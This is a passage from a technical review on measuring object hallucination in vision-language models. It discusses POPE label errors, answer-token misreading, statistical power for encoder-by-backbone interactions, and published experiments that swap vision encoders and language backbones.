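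### Wrong labels

Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine POPE's 500 photographs and agree on new labels. Of the questions labelled "yes" in POPE, 9.3% should have been "no" and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labelled "no", 1.7% should have been "yes" and 4.3% were ambiguous. The original collection's annotators had labelled a mouse and keyboard as a laptop and a scooter as a motorcycle, and had overlooked people behind glass and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw.

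Because of these errors, a model with perfect vision that said yes to half of the ambiguous questions would score only about 90% on POPE's original labels. The highest average accuracy among the 17 models was 90.5%, so differences between the best models may mostly reflect how they handle bad questions.

Suppose first that the label errors are unrelated to what makes a question hard. Ambiguous questions aside, the errors would multiply every effect in percentage points by the same factor, about 0.89, so they could not create an interaction in accuracy, but they could create one in d′. If the base model has a true d′ of 2.0 and each upgrade adds 1.0, the measured gain from the encoder upgrade is 0.72 with the small backbone and 0.54 with the large one. Converting accuracy to d′ removes the ceiling at 100% but not the lower ceiling set by the label errors.

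The label errors probably depend on difficulty, which makes the problem worse. A model needs decent vision to recognise that the "laptop" is a keyboard and a mouse, and POPE then marks its correct answer wrong. In the most extreme case, only the model with both upgrades answers the mislabelled questions correctly. POPE would then mark it wrong on about 140 of the 1,500 questions labelled "yes" and 33 of the 1,500 adversarial questions labelled "no", while marking the other three models right. That would create an apparent interaction of almost 6 percentage points against the best combination.

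Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored the models. On the random questions, false alarms roughly doubled for most models (from 48 to 101 for InternVL2.5-8B), largely because objects wrongly labelled as present now counted as absent. False alarms fell slightly on the adversarial questions. The F1 ranking changed a great deal, with InternVL2.5-26B falling from first to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B rising from twelfth to second.

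With the original labels, those two models were almost equally accurate, at 89.5% and 89.4%. With the corrected labels, the 78-billion-parameter model leads by 94.9% to 91.6%. Even that lead seems to come from response bias, because the corrected counts give the larger model a d′ of about 3.3 and the smaller one 3.4. So the labels and the choice of score can each change the apparent effect of model size by several points, about the size of the interactions an experimenter would be looking for.

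*SpecLook* (2026) shows how much of a strong system's error can be due to labels. Its system answers some questions after a single look at the image, and 234 of those answers were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the new labels, 137 of the 234 were right and another 41 were about ambiguous questions. On the adversarial questions, correcting the labels also increased the system's lead over a rival from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the model it was paired with.

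### Misread answers

Software also has to determine whether a model answered yes or no. It can compare the scores the model gives to a "yes" token and a "no" token, but a language model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of each word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B always produced the capitalised versions with a leading space in 9,000 POPE questions. Comparing the lower-case versions without a space therefore meant comparing two tokens the model never produced.

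On the adversarial questions, this comparison scored 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". The measured share of "yes" answers rose from 45.2% to 76.0%, and F1 fell from 82.2% to 76.1%. Calculating d′ would not have corrected the error, because the misreading changes d′ from 1.95 to 1.58 as well as $c$ from +0.19 to −0.94.

Jayakumar and Thilak then tried the same two tokens on four other models. The table compares the resulting F1 on adversarial questions with the F1 from looking up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary.

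| Model | F1 with LLaVA-1.5's two unused tokens | F1 with the model's own tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.5% | 80.0% | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1% | 82.2% | 6.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.7% | 81.8% | 11.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7% | 84.6% | 17.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.7% | 85.2% | 18.5 |

The misreading lowers scores by an amount that depends heavily on the language backbone, so it doesn't cancel out of the interaction contrast as an equal drop for every model would. A model that always says yes scores 66.7%, so the software measured practically nothing on the last two models. If it were used in a crossed design with one LLaMA backbone and one Qwen backbone, a better encoder would improve the LLaMA score and leave the Qwen score at about 66.7%, which would look like an extreme case of diminishing returns.

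Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" agreed with the correct token comparison on four of the five models. On InstructBLIP it gave 66.7%, because the decoded text did not begin with the answer.

It is hard to know how much this affects published results. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that test methods for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and none stated how the answers were read. The papers' adversarial F1 scores for the unmodified model ranged from 73.5% to 82.1%, and five of the six claimed improvements smaller than the 6.1 points that the choice of tokens alone can produce. But Jayakumar and Thilak could not establish that any of the six used the wrong tokens. They also tested LLaVA-1.5 with weights compressed to 4 bits, so the error might be larger or smaller at full precision. Researchers could settle the matter with little extra work by saving the generated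 token for every question.

### Why interactions need more data

Suppose a balanced two-by-two experiment collects $N$ independent answers, a quarter from each model, and each answer has standard deviation $\sigma$. The encoder's main effect compares one half of the answers with the other. The interaction contrast adds and subtracts four averages, each from only a quarter of the answers. Their standard errors are

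$$SE_{\text{main}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad SE_{\text{int}} = \sqrt{4 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The interaction estimate is therefore twice as noisy as the main effect estimate. If the interaction is also half as large, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of the main effect's. Noise falls with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes $4^2 = 16$ times the data.

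*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) calculates that an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such an experiment does find a statistically significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. An early paper's report of a large interaction between vision encoder and language model could well be such an overestimate.

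The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. If the two are equally large, detecting the interaction takes 4 times as much data as detecting the main effect, and if the interaction is twice as large, it takes the same amount. When the encoder's effect reverses sign between backbones, the interaction is always more than twice the main effect. In the earlier invented table, the strong encoder changed the hallucination rate by −10 points on the small backbone and +2 on the large one. That interaction is three times the main effect, so detecting it would take less than half as much data.

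However, detecting an interaction is easier than showing that the encoder's effect changes direction. With 3,000 independent questions per model, the 12-point contrast in that table would be almost 8 standard errors from zero. The 2-point increase on the large backbone would be only 1.9 standard errors from zero, so the better encoder may not have done any harm there.

With the same number of questions, the 2.9-point contrast in the d′ example would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so it would have about an even chance of being statistically significant.

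Real experiments do somewhat better because all four models answer the same questions. If a photograph is dark, all of them are likely to struggle, and the difficulty cancels out of the comparison. For each question $q$, write 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and calculate

$$\delta_q = (y_{22q} - y_{12q}) - (y_{21q} - y_{11q}).$$

The interaction contrast is the average of $\delta_q$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $\delta_q$ divided by the square root of the number of questions. If correctness has a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of models, the standard error in the example falls from 1.4 points to 1.0.

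POPE's questions are not independent, though, because there are six about each photograph and an unusual photograph can affect all six. If $\delta_q$ has a correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same photograph, the variance is $1 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.5$ times as large as the simple calculation suggests. Averaging $\delta_q$ within each photograph and calculating the standard error from the 500 averages accounts for this correlation. Combining the random, popular and adversarial sets also adds less information than the number of questions suggests, because all three use the same photographs and the same 1,500 questions about present objects.

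### How many training runs

Repeating a test on one finished model tells us little about whether a measured interaction comes from chance. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B three times, always taking the most probable token, and got standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task it checked. It warns against treating this spread as the uncertainty of the score, since most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of test items. The spread also leaves out variation from training. If developers trained the same encoder and backbone again with a different random seed, which sets things like the initial values of new parameters and the order of the examples, they would get a slightly different model.

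The best available figures for how much POPE scores vary between training runs come from *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026). Liu and Wu trained two variants of LLaVA-1.5-7B three times each, and the standard deviations of the POPE score were 0.2 and 0.1 points. These figures probably underestimate the variation in a crossed design, because Liu and Wu trained only about 3% of the parameters and used the examples in the same order in each run. They trained each 13-billion-parameter version only once. One of those versions scored about half a point lower on POPE than its neighbours, which they attribute to having only one run.

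Training more of the model, or training on less data, can make the variation much larger. *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022) trained models ten times on each of its vision-and-language tasks. The best and worst runs differed by more than 1 point on nine tasks, and the least stable task had a standard deviation of 0.87. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts models to detect objects from a few examples, three seeds gave scores of 6.8, 11.6 and 15.0 on one dataset.

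*PaliGemma* (2024) compares changes in its results with two standard deviations of repeated runs. Interactions need a larger threshold. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the contrast between four single runs has a standard deviation of $2s$, so two standard deviations are $4s$. The threshold is 0.8 points with Liu and Wu's larger figure for $s$, and 3.5 points with the 0.87 from the least stable task.

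With $K$ training runs per cell, the part of the standard error due to training is $2s/\sqrt{K}$. An 80% chance of detecting a contrast of $C$ points requires a standard error of about $C/2.8$, so

$$K \approx 31\left(\frac{s}{C}\right)^2.$$

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per cell for a 3-point contrast | For a 2-point contrast | For a 1-point contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1 | 1 | 2 |
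| 0.5 points | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 points | 3 | 7 | 26 |

The table is optimistic because it assumes that the experimenter already knows $s$ and ignores the noise from the questions. One run per cell gives no estimate of $s$. Three per cell is a sensible minimum because the twelve runs then give a usable estimate, but contrasts of 1 or 2 points may well need more. More runs don't reduce the noise from the questions. If the questions contribute a standard error of 1.0 points, as in the example above, a 1-point contrast would need about eight times as many questions as one POPE set contains.

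Small experiments can be repeated with several seeds. *VLA-Retain* (2026) trained two robot-control models on new camera views with three seeds each and measured how this affected their performance under other changes in conditions. One model got worse by 4.0, 5.0 and 7.1 points, and the other improved by 1.9, 3.8 and 1.2. Three seeds are few, but the effect was negative in one model and positive in the other every time, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference.

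### A model for the individual answers

A mixed-effects logistic regression can deal with the shared questions, the photographs and the training runs together. Let $y = 1$ if run $k$ of the model with encoder $i$ and backbone $j$ answers question $q$ correctly, and let $m(q)$ be the photograph that the question is about. Then

$$\operatorname{logit} P(y_{ijkq}=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_i + \beta_2 B_j + \beta_3 E_i B_j + u_q + v_{m(q)} + r_{ijk}.$$

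$E_i$ is −½ for the weak encoder and +½ for the strong one, and $B_j$ codes the two backbones the same way. With this coding, $\beta_3$ is the interaction contrast in log-odds. The terms $u_q$, $v_{m(q)}$ and $r_{ijk}$ represent how easy the question is, how easy the photograph is and how well the training run went. The analyst treats each as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates that distribution's variance.

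Leaving out $r_{ijk}$ would be a serious mistake because it would treat 3,000 answers from one training run as 3,000 independent tests of that encoder and backbone. The term is useful only if each pair is trained more than once. With one run per pair, the data cannot separate $\beta_3$ from the effect of a bad run.

The equation also assumes that the better encoder helps equally, in log-odds, with every question, but it probably helps more with a question about a distant fork than with one about a bus that fills the picture. The analyst can let the encoder's effect, the backbone's effect and their interaction vary between questions by adding $a_q E_i + b_q B_j + g_q E_i B_j$, with random $a_q$, $b_q$ and $g_q$. This usually increases the standard error of $\beta_3$, which then better reflects the uncertainty about new questions.

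Because this regression predicts whether an answer is correct, it still mixes sensitivity with bias. To separate them, one can predict the "yes" answers instead, with $T_q = +½$ for present objects and −½ for absent ones:

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left[P(\text{yes}_{ijkq})\right] = -c_{ij} + d'_{ij}\,T_q + \text{question, photograph and run terms}.$$

The run terms here need one part for bias and another, multiplied by $T_q$, for sensitivity. $c_{ij}$ and $d'_{ij}$ each have an encoder effect, a backbone effect and a product term. An interaction in $d'$ means that how much the better encoder helps the model tell present objects from absent ones depends on the backbone. If the interaction is in $c$, the combination of encoder and backbone changes how readily the model says yes, and this alone can produce a sign reversal in POPE accuracy.

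## What changes when an encoder or a language model is swapped

Vision encoders differ from one another in several ways at once, and so do language models. A developer who replaces LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder with SigLIP-SO400M, a newer encoder also trained on captioned images, typically gets more parameters, larger input images, more visual tokens and different training data. If the new model hallucinates less, any of these changes could be the reason, and a regression with one binary variable for the encoder and one for the language model cannot separate them.

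### The parts of encoder quality

The table lists four encoders in commonly used versions. ViT stands for vision transformer, and the letter after it gives the size (B for base, L for large, H for huge, g for giant). The last number is the patch width in pixels.

| Encoder | Parameters | Picture width | Visual tokens | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 224 pixels | 196 | Match images with captions |
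| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 336 pixels | 576 | Match images with captions |
| SigLIP-SO400M/14 | about 400 million | 384 pixels | 729 | Match images with captions, with a different loss and dataset |
| ViT-L/16 classifier | about 304 million | 384 pixels | 576 | Sort images into categories |

The encoder in the second row has 3.5 times as many parameters as the one in the first and produces 2.9 times as many visual tokens. For small objects, the extra tokens may matter more than the extra parameters. A fork that takes up 5% of a photograph's width is narrower than one patch in ViT-B/16's 14-column grid but wider than one patch in ViT-L/14's 24-column grid.

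CLIP ViT-L/14 and the classifier have the same number of parameters and visual tokens, so they differ mainly in their training. CLIP was trained on images with captions, the classifier on images with category labels, and DINOv2, another popular encoder, on images alone.

Encoders also differ in how easily a projector can translate their features for a language model. Two encoders may both distinguish forks from knives, but one may need far more captioned examples before the language model can name either. The difficulty also depends on the language model, because the projector has to map the features into that model's embedding space.

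### The parts of backbone scale

The most common size comparison uses Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. Both are chat models made by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that users had shared, so the family, training text and instruction tuning are much the same. The larger model has 40 layers instead of 32 and is wider, representing each token with 5,120 numbers instead of 4,096. LLaVA-1.5's projector has to match that width, so it grows too, from about 21 million parameters to 31 million.

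Comparisons across families are much harder to interpret. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for LLaVA-1.5's design with a CLIP encoder and three language model backbones. AutoHallusion, the second test in the table, uses images with conflicting content designed to induce hallucinations.

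| Backbone | POPE accuracy | AutoHallusion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 87.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.7% | 53.2% |

The Llama model does about as well as Vicuna with less than half the parameters. Of the two 3-billion-parameter models, one leads by 2 points on POPE and the other by 9 points on AutoHallusion. They differ in training text, instruction tuning and width (3,072 and 2,048), and any of these could explain the gaps. Even the half-point gap between Vicuna and Llama could come from the training recipe, since Wang and colleagues gained 0.7 points on the Llama model just by training the encoder too. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of size by comparing these three backbones.

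### Why each pair needs its own projector

Suppose a new encoder $g_B$ produces exactly the same information as the old one, $g_A$, but arranges it differently:

$$g_B(X) = R\, g_A(X),$$

where $R$ is an invertible matrix, such as one that shuffles the order of the features. The old projector $W$ would now send $W R\, g_A(X)$ to the backbone, which would be gibberish to it. The projector that restores the original visual tokens is $W R^{-1}$. Without retraining, an equally good encoder would look terrible. In practice the old projector often can't even accept the new features, since CLIP ViT-B/16 produces vectors of 768 numbers and CLIP ViT-L/14 produces vectors of 1,024.

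Swapping the language model causes the same problem at the projector's output. Because LLaVA's second training stage adapts the language model to one encoder's features, a fair comparison should also repeat that stage after a swap.

Researchers usually give every pair the same training examples. This equalises the data but not the computation. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bigger Encoders Always Better in Vision Large Models?*, estimate the cost of projector training as

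$$C \approx 2N_{\text{ViT}}D_{\text{img}} + 6N_{\text{LLM}}(D_{\text{img}} + D_{\text{txt}}),$$

where $N$ is a number of parameters and $D$ a number of image or text tokens. With Vicuna-7B, CLIP ViT-L/14 and 40 text tokens per picture (an assumption), the encoder accounts for about 1% of the cost. A 1-billion-parameter encoder with the same 576 tokens would add only 3%. Raising the number of visual tokens to 729 would add 25%, and switching to Vicuna-13B would add 85%. A model with CLIP ViT-B/16 and its 196 tokens would be so cheap that, for the same computation, it could train on 2.6 times as many pictures. Whether it should get them depends on whether data or computation is the scarce resource.

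Training every pair on the same number of examples also doesn't bring each one equally close to its best performance. An encoder trained on captions already produces features partly aligned with text, so the projector has less to learn than it does with an encoder trained on images alone. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of encoder. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with the ViT-L/16 classifier after removing all the examples they could find of certain concepts, such as zebras and umbrellas. The encoder could classify zebras, and the language model could answer questions about them, but the combined model named the missing concepts in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data.

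Some of its mistakes were ordinary object hallucinations, such as describing a woman's umbrella as a kite and a zebra as a giraffe. So a model can hallucinate even though its encoder distinguishes the objects and its backbone contains knowledge about them, because nothing in training connected the two. In a smaller model, more elaborate projectors barely helped, raising detection from 1.2% with a linear projector to 2.2% at best. But about 20 training examples that escaped filtering because they spelled "tooth brush" as two words were enough to make the large model much better at detecting toothbrushes.

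Gideoni and colleagues did not repeat the removal with a CLIP encoder, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the drop CLIP would have avoided. It does suggest that a small, equal training budget would favour encoders already aligned with text.

### Early tests of encoder size

In 2023, many vision-language models used either a ViT-L encoder with about 300 million parameters or a ViT-g with about a billion. Garg and Bas (2023), in *On the Performance of Multimodal Language Models*, compared the two with a Vicuna-7B backbone. They placed a Q-Former, a small network that condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors, between the encoder and the backbone, so both encoders supplied the same number of visual tokens. They tested each encoder with a frozen backbone and with a trained one. This small crossed design varies the encoder and whether the backbone is trained, but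 not the backbone's size.

| Test | Gain from ViT-g, frozen backbone | Gain from ViT-g, trained backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, graded by GPT-4 | +5.2 | +3.7 |
| NoCaps captions (CIDEr score) | +22.8 | +15.4 |
| ScienceQA accuracy | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Visual Spatial Reasoning accuracy | +0.7 | −2.5 |

With the trained backbone, the larger encoder lowered accuracy on spatial relations from 52.7% to 50.2%, about what guessing would give, although Garg and Bas write that it helps "across the board". On all four tests, the larger encoder gained less when the backbone was trained. This looks like diminishing returns, with backbone training partly making up for a weaker encoder. The evidence is thin, since the open questions cover only 30 images, and none of the four tests measures object hallucination.

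A year later, Li, Liang and colleagues varied the sizes of both components. They joined four CLIP encoders to Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B and trained only the projector, on 1 to 10 million image-caption pairs from the CC12M dataset. Further runs on other data brought the total to 120 experiments. They measured the loss on unseen captions, which is lower when the model gives the correct words a higher probability. The table shows the effect of each encoder upgrade, averaged over the ten amounts of data.

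| Encoder upgrade | Change in loss, Vicuna-7B | Change in loss, Vicuna-13B | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million to 304 million | −0.104 | −0.098 | +0.006 |
| 304 million to 632 million | −0.027 | −0.024 | +0.003 |
| 632 million to 1.01 billion | +0.003 | +0.006 | +0.003 |

The effects are very nearly additive. All three contrasts lean towards diminishing returns, but they are tiny, and the first ranges from −0.007 to +0.017 depending on the amount of data. The first upgrade also reduces the patch width from 16 pixels to 14, which raises the number of visual tokens from 196 to 256 at the usual image size of 224 pixels. Some of its large benefit may therefore come from the extra tokens.

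Upgrading to the largest encoder did not help on average, although that encoder is slightly better at classifying images (78.4% versus 78.0% on ImageNet). The best encoder depended on the amount of training data. With 1 million pairs, the largest encoder had the lowest loss on both backbones, but with 10 million the second largest did. On LAION-400M, a noisier collection of captioned images, the second largest was better at every amount of data, although the paper's text mistakenly states the reverse.

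These results are weak evidence about hallucination, because a language model can lower its caption loss either by using the image better or by guessing better from the preceding words. With the 304-million-parameter encoder, Vicuna-13B's loss is about 0.08 lower than Vicuna-7B's, and either or both of these could explain the difference.

### Encoder swaps on hallucination tests

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Priors* that researchers blame the language prior for hallucination too readily, and that many errors, especially in short answers, have a visual origin. To support this, they changed what LLaVA-1.5-7B received from the visual side and measured its average accuracy on the three POPE sets.

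| Change | POPE accuracy | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 84.2% | |
| Add random noise to the picture | 73.9% | −10.3 |
| Shrink the picture to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% | −9.1 |
| Switch to CLIP ViT-B/16 | 82.2% | −2.0 |
| Switch to SigLIP-SO400M | 86.4% | +2.2 |

The first two changes do not alter the trained model, so they give fairly clean evidence that worse pictures cause more errors. They probably make the effect of lost detail look larger than it is, because the model learned from mostly clear pictures and then had to interpret degraded ones. The encoder swaps avoid this problem but change several properties at once. Xu and colleagues do not report the resolution or number of visual tokens for either new encoder, or how they retrained the rest of the model. They must have trained at least a new projector, since the feature vectors have different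 lengths.

Switching to SigLIP removed about 14% of the baseline's errors on POPE, so visual quality does cause some of the wrong answers. But 13.6% of answers were still wrong, and the swap doesn't show how many of those errors come from the language model's prior, the encoder's remaining flaws, or POPE's faulty labels.

A second experiment compares two ways of fine-tuning the same model. Xu and colleagues altered pictures by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, until LLaVA gave a wrong answer. They then trained it to place the original picture, but not the altered one, close to the matching text. Accuracy on POPE rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, but only to 84.9% when they used hallucinated captions as the negative examples instead. This is decent evidence that visual training signals helped more, but it doesn't show that the improvement took place in the encoder, because the fine-tuning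 also updated the backbone, at a learning rate 20 times the encoder's. The benefit was much smaller in free descriptions, where the share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.8% to 49.4%.

Wang and colleagues compared six encoders, all with 336-pixel images and 576 visual tokens. Besides CLIP and DINOv2, they tested two general-purpose encoders (EVA-02 and ConvNeXt), SAM (trained to outline objects) and Vary (trained to read text). Their benchmark, VHBench-10, contains about 10,000 pairs of captions. In each pair, one caption is accurate, and GPT-4o-mini inserted one of ten kinds of error into the other. A model makes a mistake if it assigns the false caption a higher probability. The POPE results below all use the 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

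| Encoder | POPE accuracy | POPE hits | POPE false alarms | VHBench: wrong object | VHBench: wrong colour | VHBench: wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.7% | 81.1% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| DINOv2 | 87.7% | 82.6% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| EVA-02 | 87.0% | 86.0% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.6% | 81.9% | 8.7% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| SAM | 80.6% | 85.6% | 24.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
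| Vary | 74.2% | 87.4% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 11.5% | 8.4% |

CLIP and DINOv2 have the same POPE accuracy but make different mistakes. CLIP makes four times as many colour errors, while DINOv2 does worse on written text. Which encoder is better depends on the pictures and questions, so an interaction between encoder quality and language model size measured with this pair on POPE could look quite different on a test of colours.

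The encoder also affects how readily the model answers yes, so response bias does not come from the language model alone. With Vary, the model recognises more of the objects that are present than with CLIP, but it also reports 39% of the absent ones as present. Its d′ is about 1.4, compared with 2.5 for CLIP, and its criterion shifts toward yes, from +0.35 to −0.43.

Some of the smaller gaps may be chance. The published error rates for written text are consistent with a set of 371 caption pairs, on which Vary and ConvNeXt would each have made 31 mistakes and CLIP 35. Wang and colleagues attribute Vary's low error rate on text to its specialised training, but ConvNeXt did equally well without that training. The colour rates are consistent with a set of about 1,600 pairs, so the difference between CLIP and DINOv2 on colour is much less likely to be chance. Using the same picture size for every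 encoder may also have put SAM and Vary at a disadvantage, because they were designed for pictures 1,024 pixels wide.

### What predicts failure across 37 encoders

An encoder's readiness for text alignment might be a better guide to its usefulness than its parameter count. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models, each with a different ViT-B encoder, so the encoders were similar in size. Eleven were standard encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and image classifiers. The other 26 were versions fine-tuned for narrower tasks, such as detecting watermarks or recognising facial expressions.

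To measure alignment, they asked whether the encoder and the language model group the same things together. For each of $n$ captioned pictures, one finds the $k$ most similar pictures according to the encoder, $V_i$, and the $k$ most similar captions according to the language model, $L_i$. The score is the average overlap:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V_i \cap L_i|}{k}.$$

Models with higher alignment tended to do better on four tests of known weaknesses. These include VLMBias, with questions such as how many legs a three-legged chicken has, and MMVP, which uses pairs of pictures that CLIP has trouble telling apart. But alignment had almost no correlation with scores on two tests of visual reasoning. Gideoni and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment doesn't just reflect a generally better encoder.

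That control is only partly convincing. If all 37 models do badly on the reasoning tests, no property of the encoder could predict their scores. Fine-tuning an encoder to spot watermarks may also damage both its vision and its alignment, so alignment would predict failures without causing them. And many of the 37 encoders descend from the same few, so they are not independent cases. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that improving alignment reduces these failures. None of the six tests is POPE or CHAIR, so the link to object hallucination remains a reasonable guess.

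Still, the result matters for interactions because $m$ depends on both the encoder and the language model. A new language model changes $L_i$, so the encoder best aligned with one language model may not be best aligned with another. Swapping language models could therefore change the ranking of encoders, even if the two models were the same size.

### Isolated factors and packages

Few of these swaps change only one thing. Altering the image while keeping the model fixed comes closest. Shrinking the image and then enlarging it to its original size would remove detail without changing the number of visual tokens. In Li, Liang and colleagues' experiment, the steps from 304 million to 632 million and 1.01 billion parameters mostly isolate encoder size, because the encoders share a training method, image dataset and patch size. Moving from Vicuna-7B to Vicuna-13B mostly isolates language model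 size, if size includes greater width, more layers and a larger projector.

Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, or Vicuna with Llama, changes several properties at once. The comparison can help a developer choose between the models, but it can't show whether resolution, training objective or parameter count caused the difference. Even comparing two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, usually changes the resolution and the number of visual tokens too.

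Testing the diminishing-returns and complementarity claims requires a clean swap only for the language model. The backbones should come from one family, so that size is the main difference between them. The encoder upgrade can change several things at once, provided that it is the same for every backbone and that each encoder-backbone pair gets enough training for its projector to adapt.

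## Object hallucination when encoder and language model are varied together

The published experiment closest to this design is in *LLaVA-MORE* (Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues, 2025), which paired each of five vision encoders with two language backbones, Phi-4 with 3.8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Every pair went through LLaVA's usual two training stages on the same data, with the encoder frozen throughout. The experiment's weakness is that the backbones come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

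The table gives their POPE scores, where higher is better. SigLIP2 is a successor to SigLIP that adds training objectives such as captioning. One version of DINOv2 uses registers, which are a few extra tokens not tied to any patch.

| Encoder | Visual tokens | Phi-4-3.8B | Gemma-2-9B | Effect of the larger backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 576 | 85.9 | 86.8 | +0.9 |
| DINOv2 | 256 | 85.5 | 85.3 | −0.2 |
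| DINOv2 with registers | 256 | 85.2 | 84.0 | −1.2 |
| SigLIP | 729 | 86.4 | 86.1 | −0.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 729 | 86.5 | 86.1 | −0.4 |

Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 raises the score by 0.6 points with the small backbone and lowers it by 0.7 with the large one, an interaction contrast of −1.3. At face value, this is more than diminishing returns, because the newer encoder makes the larger model hallucinate more. The effect of a larger backbone also changes sign, from +0.9 with CLIP to −0.4 with SigLIP2, so no rescaling of the score could remove the interaction.

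Other upgrades in the same table point elsewhere.

| Encoder upgrade | Gain with 3.8B | Gain with 9B | Contrast | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP to SigLIP2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 | Sign-reversing |
| DINOv2 to SigLIP2 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | Nearly additive |
| DINOv2 to CLIP | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.1 | Growing |
| DINOv2 with registers to CLIP | +0.7 | +2.8 | +2.1 | Growing |

Switching from DINOv2 to CLIP supports the complementarity claim, but switching from CLIP to SigLIP2 with the same backbones, recipe and test supports the opposite.

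### What the averages hide

In an analysis of variance, the encoder accounts for about 79% of the variation among the ten scores, the backbone for 2%, and the interaction plus noise for 19%. The backbone's share is small because its gains with some encoders cancel its losses with others, not because its effect is always small. The effect ranges from +0.9 points with CLIP to −1.2 with the register version of DINOv2, and averages −0.24.

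The encoder's 79% share is no more robust, because it comes almost entirely from the two DINOv2 encoders. Without them, the encoder accounts for 2%, the backbone for 1%, and their interaction for the other 97%. Averaged over the two backbones, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 score within 0.1 points of one another. The encoder's average effect wouldn't help a developer choose among these three, since CLIP is the worst of them with Phi-4 and the best with Gemma.

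DINOv2 also received the smallest images (224 pixels wide, compared with 336 for CLIP and 384 for SigLIP) and produced fewer than half as many visual tokens as CLIP. Resolution may therefore explain part of the 79%.

### Could the reversal be chance?

If the scores are accuracies and the 8,910 answers per model are independent, the standard error is about 0.37 points for each score and 0.74 for the contrast. The contrast of −1.3 is then about 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

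The answers are not independent, but the two main corrections for this roughly cancel. Only about 5,900 of the 8,910 questions are distinct, which raises the standard error of the contrast to about 1.0. A correlation of 0.5 between models answering the same questions then lowers it to 0.74.

Training adds more noise, and Cocchi and colleagues report only one score per pair. If separate runs vary by 0.2 points, the larger figure that Liu and Wu found for a LLaVA-1.5 model, the standard error rises to about 0.84. The contrast could then plausibly lie between about −3 and +0.3. Five encoders also allow ten pairwise comparisons, so one contrast of this size is not very surprising. Under the same assumptions, noise alone would produce a total interaction at least as large as the one in the table about one time in six.

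The scoring is another reason for doubt, because the column heading "POPE" could mean accuracy or F1, and F1 is more sensitive to a reluctance to say yes. For example, a model with a d′ of 2.2 and no bias scores 86.4 on either measure. If its criterion moves from 0 to +0.2, accuracy falls by 0.5 points and F1 by 1.1. A slight change in how readily one of the four models says yes could therefore produce most of the contrast, even if all four could tell present from absent objects equally well.

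The way Cocchi and colleagues chose the backbones may also have favored CLIP. They first trained five backbones with CLIP, then paired the best small one and the best medium-sized one with the other encoders. Gemma-2-9B with CLIP had the highest POPE score of the first round. Chance tends to inflate the highest score in a group slightly, and they reused this one for CLIP in the encoder comparison, while the other encoders' scores came from new runs. The bias on POPE is probably small, because they judged the backbones on all their benchmarks together.

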